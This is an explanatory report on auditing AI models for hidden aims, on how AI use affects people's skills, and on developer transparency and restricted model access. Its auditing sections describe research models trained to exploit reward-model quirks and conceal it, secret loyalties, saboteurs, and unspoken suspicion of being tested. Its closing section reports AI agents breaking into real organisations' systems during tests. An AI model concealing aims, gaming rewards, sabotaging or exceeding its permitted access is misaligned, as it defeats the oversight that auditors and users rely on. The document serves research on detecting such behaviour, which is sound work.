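Researchers trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. The fake study listed 52 quirks in how these programs score, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the quirks and to conceal this. Its hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, regardless of the effect on users.

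*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's aim. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed could only question the model through an API, while access to the weights and training data led to success. But there were only four teams, and we can't tell from the game whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

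Researchers have since replayed the game with AI agents as the auditors. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), earlier agents succeeded with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, but only if its makers had trained it on the same documents as the model. The tool may therefore have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data.

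The researchers built a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into English. One program describes the activations, another tries to rebuild them from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. Agents using this tool sometimes found the model's hidden aim without seeing any training data, but building the tool required access to the model's weights.

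The training data was still very useful. Agents with access to only the early training documents often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to be in the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

### Success rates by tool

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, using four combinations of training methods, and trained them all not to confess. Several of the behaviours would serve somebody's interests, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, criticising AI regulation, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any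 of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could do besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Answers | 35.5% |
| Read records of automated test conversations | Answers | 30.9% |
| Write the start of the model's replies | Answers, with control of the format | 51.6% |
| Make the model write the user's messages | Answers, with control of the format | 53.2% |
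| Make the model continue plain text | Answers, with control of the format | 58.0% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best methods used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than ordinary chat. They work by getting the model out of the role in which it has learned to be discreet. For example, when the model that praised Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and detected the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. Ordinary chat apps don't offer these methods, so an auditor who is promised "access to answers" should ask whether that access includes them.

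Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped less than one might expect from the 2025 game. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Some tools produced so much noise that the agent followed false leads, and pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have. Still, the tools helped a lot in particular cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 with an activation-reading tool.

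Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The groups had the same behaviours and differed only in their training, so no single figure can describe how well audits work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits detected secret loyalties poorly.

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. That rate could matter a great deal if hidden aims are rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden aim, and an audit catches 58% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 6 models correctly and about 50 wrongly.

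### What answers, internals and training data reveal

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model helps in answering different questions about it. They trained small auditing programs and varied the programs' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of a model's internals they could see.

When auditors measured how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and larger programs helped much more than access to the model's internals. A difference in treatment shows up in the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs to collect enough answers, as in the example of the tilted bid rankings.

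Access to the model's internals mattered much more when the auditor had to detect a developer secretly replacing the model's answer with its answer to a different input, as a supplier might do to pass an audit. Auditing programs given only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Access to the model's confidence scores and all its internal layers raised the average score to roughly 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

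Goyal and colleagues also trained programs to detect lies told by four language models. Without access to the models' internal layers, the programs scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. But these scores are for the kind of lie the programs were trained on. On new kinds, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, more access made the results worse. An auditor who has seen only one kind of deception could therefore be badly overconfident about detecting another.

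Training data can help explain why a model behaves as it does. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model internally represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This helped Anthropic find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A user could have noticed the behaviour, and someone with the weights could have found the internal representation, but both would have needed the training data to learn that this was probably a mistake.

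Training records could also show whether a model's bias towards a sister company was deliberate, but only if they are complete. A company that had planted the bias would have a strong incentive to remove the incriminating documents, which the organisers of an auditing game don't have.

### Does a model's written reasoning reveal its motives?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might read it to learn what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test whether the reasoning reveals this by adding a hint to a question, checking whether the hint changes the answer, and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned the hints that had changed their answers, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

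How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor who tested only harmful hints would conclude that the model almost always acknowledges hints.

Researchers can sometimes detect an influence on a model from its internal activity before it has written anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple detectors on internal activity from before the model began reasoning. The detectors matched another AI model, which read the full reasoning, at predicting whether the model would use a hint.

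Models may also suspect that they are being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. Their tool found signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned any suspicion. But the tool is far from reliable because it invents details, so its makers look for recurring themes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study which found that nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

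An outsider can often learn more by changing the question and asking again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach with an investigating agent. In one case, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled the model. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars and needs no access to the model's internals.

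Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions. Models also seemed to have no special insight into themselves, since a model predicted its own reactions no better than a different model trained on the same examples did.

The ministry would therefore probably get better evidence by swapping the bidders' names and rerunning the ranking than by asking the model to explain itself. But the tester has to think of the right change to make. If the model favoured the sister company only in contracts above a certain size, swapping names on smaller contracts would not reveal the bias.

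### What small test models show about large ones

Most of these experiments use models that researchers built for the purpose, and a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 very small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others, and the most realistic method often produced the quirks that were hardest to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports a correlation between how realistic a test model is and how easy it is to audit.

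The three tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment had all helped auditors in earlier games with purpose-built models. Those models' quirks tended to show up as ideas unrelated to the conversation, which made them possible to spot. Behaviour that arises naturally is usually a response to something in the conversation, so it doesn't look out of place. A real planted loyalty might fall between the two, because someone put it there deliberately but could have mixed it into ordinary training.

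Tests on small models are therefore better at exposing weak audit methods than at proving that a method is good. If a method misses a simple quirk in a small model, nobody should rely on it for a large one, but a method that finds the quirk may still fail on a large model. Larger models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is why Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that auditors can no longer rely on a model's answers alone. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the findings on models' unspoken suspicion of being tested support its argument. But auditors are improving too, and the agent in AuditBench was far less capable than the best models available now.

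In the most realistic game, from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor was given five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, while the agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. This is encouraging, but the researcher was an Anthropic employee using the company's own methods, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

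### Deeper access and its costs

The obvious remedy is to give outside auditors more access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access from "grey-box" access to some of a model's internals and "white-box" access to all of them, including the ability to retrain the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, source code and internal test results. It reports that everything beyond black-box access is rare and that developers decide who gets it.

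| Access | What it can reveal | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Unequal treatment of people or firms | Others may copy the model's abilities |
| Some internals | Some lies and swapped answers | Others may work out the model's size and design |
| Weights and retraining | Knowledge and aims the model does not state | Theft or misuse of the model |
| Training data and records | What someone taught the model | Loss of trade secrets and private data |

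Giving outsiders access to a model carries real risks. An auditor who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even by accident. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also warns that adversaries could steal, tamper with or weaponise models. Sharing weights is especially risky because a company can't take back a stolen copy.

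Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards can probably deal with most of this. An auditor could study a model's internals through a controlled interface without holding the weights, or read documents in a supervised room, as auditors in other industries do. Companies would need staff to run these arrangements, and some advanced privacy technology is still too slow or cumbersome for large models. Some information is also much less sensitive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that showing auditors how a company is organised and governed carries little security risk, while withholding this information makes an audit superficial.

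Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to open up its model could offer auditors more queries or computing power instead. This seems a good trade for measuring bias, but no number of queries exposed the swapped answers. The ministry might do best to ask for unlimited tests of the exact version it uses, the full system prompt and the relevant training records, plus enough access to the model's internals to check that its answers are genuine. It could then look for both a tilt in the answers and the person responsible without holding the weights.

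Auditors also need time and the freedom to choose their questions. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. In another case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

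## Studies of skill and reliance: can people still do without AI?

A ministry that cannot audit its supplier's model can still check the model's work by hand if its staff know how. If they lose that skill, the supplier gains more leverage. Trials show fairly consistently that people who let AI do a task for them learn less about how to do it. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have, and hardly any on whether institutions become unable to work without AI.

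### Practising with AI, then working alone

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in a maths trial of four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutor version whose prompts were meant to protect learning, and some without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor version than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its users did not show a similar gain when they worked without AI.

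Adults show the same pattern after only 10 to 15 minutes with AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments in which some people solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which participants could skip.

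| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

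Most of the harm in the second experiment was among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, so people who avoid AI may do better anyway. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

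In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment resembling learning on the job. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that people who supervise AI-written code need most.

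Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups. Four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood, took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to give reliable figures, but the comparison suggests that understanding the code may take only a few extra minutes. Someone under pressure to finish still has little reason to take that extra time.

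Newer coding tools leave users even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate games in less time but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its users did little better than the others despite starting from better code, yet they still preferred the agent.

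In most of these experiments, people missed out on practice more than they lost skills they already had. Liu and colleagues cite an article on medical education that calls this "never-skilling". It is easy to overlook because no one's skills decline.

### Can AI teach instead?

AI can also teach people well. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reports on an experiment, also in autumn 2023, in which students who used an AI tutor in their rooms learned more than twice as much as those who went to class, and in less time. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* summarises four randomised trials and argues that AI tutors can produce real learning gains. The results seem to depend on how the tool handles mistakes. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging results on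 a delayed test when they built AI into maths exercises that pupils had to master before moving on, though the gains were only marginally significant.

The wider literature is large, but little of it can test cause and effect. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a November 2026 review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found only 52 studies that could, out of 1,686 papers. As Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, though neither helped consistently. An earlier edition of the review, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found clear gains while students had AI and mixed effects once they no longer had it.

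More positive summaries of the evidence may be unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in the research that peer reviewers had missed.

So AI does not have to weaken skills. But a ministry that buys an assistant to clear a backlog wants answers, which makes its purchase much more like the ordinary chatbot than the tutor.

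### Experienced doctors after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on screen. The study included only procedures done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

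However, the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the patients or the season. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial then found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then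 fell to 36.3% without it. Adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was no better than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a change in the odds of finding a growth from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, while the Polish result is compatible with a fall of 11% to 47%. A real fall of 11% to 24% would fit both, and would mean that a doctor who used to find growths in 28% of patients now finds them in roughly 23% to 26%. The studies also counted different things, and the Polish doctors could have become worse mainly at spotting very small growths. Either a moderate loss of skill or no loss is therefore plausible.

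AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors only while they were using it. Shen and Tamkin mention a similar result from a study of non-technical consultants doing data science, in which the researchers compared the consultants' new abilities to an "exoskeleton". An organisation that gives work to people who need AI to do it well depends on AI from the first day, before anyone has had time to lose skills.

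### Handing over judgement

These studies measure what people can do without AI, but not how much they rely on it in daily life. For that, *Who's in Charge?* analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the three that bear most directly on dependence:

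| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User hands over judgements of right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| User hands over personal decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User struggles to function without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

In severe cases, people sent their partners messages Claude had written, word for word, and came back for the next one, or asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Claude made these decisions because people asked it to, and seldom pushed them.

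The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Most also describe a risk rather than a known harm. Users showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice in only about 1 in 5,500 conversations, although many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether people's behaviour changed or just the mix of people leaving feedback.

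The analysis's omissions are the bigger problem for questions of power. It counts conversations, so it can't show whether one person gave up more decisions over a year. It also excludes business customers and filters out most technical work, which is where a ministry's dependence would probably begin. *Programming by Chat* (2026) fills a little of this gap by examining 11,579 real programming sessions. Developers often reported a fault with little more than "still not working" and left the assistant to find the cause. They also asked it how the code worked and whether it was correct, which can leave the assistant as the only check on its own work.

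### From people to institutions

A supplier gains much leverage only if the whole institution cannot manage without it, and none of these studies tests that. A ministry with ten weak analysts and two good ones can still check a suspicious ranking. Even if all twelve are somewhat worse without AI, they can probably still check it slowly.

Staff cuts may matter more than lost skill. Suppose a ministry has 20 analysts, AI enables eight of them to do all the work, and the other 12 leave. If the AI then becomes unavailable, the remaining eight can do 40% of the work. If each has also become a fifth less effective without AI, they can do 32%. Staff cuts account for 60 percentage points of that 68-point shortfall, and lost skill accounts for the other 8.

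An institution can also lose a skill through turnover, even if no individual loses it, when experienced staff retire and recruits who learned the job with AI replace them. Managers may not notice the loss if they judge only the finished work. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, novices using the agent produced code as accurate as experts' but understood it less.

Written procedures and training can lapse too. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. An institution can therefore recover a skill, at least when it has years to do so and the textbooks still exist. *Who's in Charge?* uses the same skill to argue that forgetting something need not disempower anyone, since a sailor with GPS can still reach their destination. That holds for the sailor, but the US government runs GPS,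 and the European Union built its own satellite system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on GPS.

Aviation is the usual precedent for reliance on automation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display. This result is worrying because AI assistants mainly take over mental tasks.

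Airlines still have pilots who can land without an autopilot, largely because regulators make them prove it in regular simulator tests. Few ministries have to show that they can work without AI. Autopilots are also a poor guide to the leverage a supplier gains from dependence, because an autopilot comes with the aircraft and its maker cannot normally withdraw it the way an AI company can close an account.

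The missing study would follow similar offices for several years, some with AI and some without, and record how many staff they kept, whether they updated their manuals, and how they coped with the AI switched off for a week. It should also test a change of supplier, because nearly all the research compares having AI with having none, and an agency in a dispute with one company can usually hire another. Staff who can't work without AI depend on AI companies as a group, but they depend on a particular company only if they would also struggle with its rivals' models, as military users might if they had to retrain.

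People's skills may transfer from one AI model to another. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that working well with AI seemed to be a separate skill, which seniority did not reliably predict. One participant's employer already hires partly on the quality of candidates' prompts. If the skill works with any model, an agency that trains its staff in it can switch models more easily. Developers in the study could also understand code they had not written when it followed their team's conventions, which suggests that shared conventions are a fairly easy way for an institution to keep understanding its own work.

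Defenders of AI at work can also reply that losing a skill is often worthwhile. Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly, and a clerk who no longer summarises documents can spend the day talking to the public. The argument is strong when the tool is cheap and sold by many firms, as calculators are. It is weaker for the skill of checking the AI's work, which people are supposed to keep when they hand over the rest of the work. Shen and Tamkin found their largest gap in that skill, and the programmers in *Programming by Chat* were already handing much of the checking to the assistant.

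## Measurements: what AI developers disclose and what they keep back

Staff who can check an AI model's work still need information about the model, and most of what outsiders know comes from its developer. Developers publish far more about their rules for users than about their training data or customers. Some also have models that hardly any outsiders can try, and the public may not hear about these until weeks after other people have started using them.

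### How the transparency index works

The best overall measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of American university researchers has published since 2023. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, including language models.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, applied to each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover how people use it and how the developer handles problems.

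A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and two smaller companies that sell to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. These scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer ones have since replaced, so they are a better guide to the companies' habits than to their current products.

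| Topic | Average share of indicators met | Example of what an indicator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | How much data did the developer use? |
| Usage data | 25% | How much do people use the model? |
| Computing power | 26% | How much computing did the final training run take? |
| Impact | 29% | What are the five largest government contracts? |
| Risks | 32% | Which risks did the developer test for before release? |
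| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% | What is the default system prompt? |
| Rules for users | 69% | Which uses does the developer forbid? |
| Protections for people who build on the model | 75% | How can they guard against attacks? |

The topics near the top of the table are highly relevant to the concentration of power, because training data can show whether a developer taught a model to favour someone, and figures on usage and government contracts would show who has come to depend on the model. No company gave detailed usage statistics for its flagship model.

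A high score also does not rule out a hidden aim. A company earns the system-prompt point by publishing the default prompt for at least one of its products. The ministry's supplier could publish that prompt and still add a secret instruction to the version the ministry uses.

### Are companies becoming more secretive?

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but most of that drop probably comes from changes to the indicators rather than from companies becoming more secretive. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

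The set of companies also changed. Nine appeared in both editions, and Wan and colleagues' figures imply that their average score fell by only 5 or 6 points, partly because the indicators were stricter. The rest of the drop came from replacing five companies that had averaged over 60 with four newcomers that averaged about 22.

Some companies clearly did disclose less, though. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but declined to in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much training data it used. Meta, whose score halved, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's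 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports on six companies themselves, and those companies scored about half as much as the others, partly because outsiders cannot find information that a company has never published.

Companies have reasons for withholding information. Google said exact figures on computing power could help rivals or bad actors work out its methods. Anthropic cited commercial confidentiality on 27 indicators. Copyright lawsuits also make it risky to reveal training data. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but IBM says its model cost about $10 million, far less than a leading system, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to lose.

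The type of customer a company serves seems to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Business customers may ask harder questions because they take on some of the risk when a model fails. With so few companies, this is only suggestive, and Amazon, one of the four, scored just 39.

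Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their flagship models' weights but scored between 26 and 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Results from models nobody else can use

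The index covers only released models. Outsiders know about unreleased ones mainly from what companies and their partners announce.

Some of the clearest examples come from mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* notes that in August 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits a research system running a non-public Anthropic model, which PSI did not name.

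Anyone with the right software can check that proof, but they cannot learn from it who else has the model or what the model can do outside mathematics. A rival startup could not have used the model to look for the same proof. Mathematicians also have a strong incentive to announce a result, whereas a company that used an unreleased model to trade shares or plan a lobbying campaign would have good reason to hide it.

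A developer can also build up private knowledge before telling anyone. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released hundreds of significant mathematical results on a single day in October. Knowing a theorem early gives a developer very little power, but knowing about a flaw in everyone's software could give it much more.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

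On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

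The safety case for limiting the model's release is strong. The ability to find flaws is as useful for breaking into systems as for fixing them, and a general release would have given it to attackers before defenders had time to write and install repairs. According to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had assessed before. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

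Anthropic did give people outside the project some information, including a 244-page document about the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. For many flaws that nobody had yet repaired, the company also published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match and so verify what it knew in April. However, people who ran the affected software in April could not tell from the hash that they were exposed.

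European banks also could not test their own systems with Anthropic's Mythos model. Large American banks had access by 21 April, when Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that European banks would follow. Four weeks later the European banks were still waiting, although Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had no access. With access, a regulator could look for things the developer had missed or preferred not to mention in a briefing.

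Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to this power. Anthropic shared control over access with the White House, which opposed widening it on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, defended Anthropic's caution. He suggested that it might want only the best outside testers and the smallest risk of a leak, and pointed out that the British institute had a track record while the EU's AI Office did not.

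OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its security model with EU authorities, and its executive George Osborne argued that AI companies should not be the sole judges of cyber safety. His point is fair, though OpenAI is a competitor with something to gain. By November, OpenAI was also limiting its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

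Anthropic widened access in June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, mostly those where a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest Mythos as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Ordinary customers now get most of the model's abilities, and Anthropic reserves the rest for vetted organisations.

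Safety concerns justify a delay better than they justify letting the developer decide who waits. Anthropic's criteria were reasonable, and none of these reports describes a partner using the model against a rival. But a European bank that disagreed with the criteria had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to do such work.

A developer's head start from any one model may be short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and Mozilla puts the best open-weight models roughly four months behind the best closed ones. But a developer that keeps producing better models can renew its head start with each one, which is why many scenarios of AI-assisted takeover involve exclusive access.

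### Learning late about what went wrong

News emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the incident that outside researchers later investigated. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic said the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their own models.

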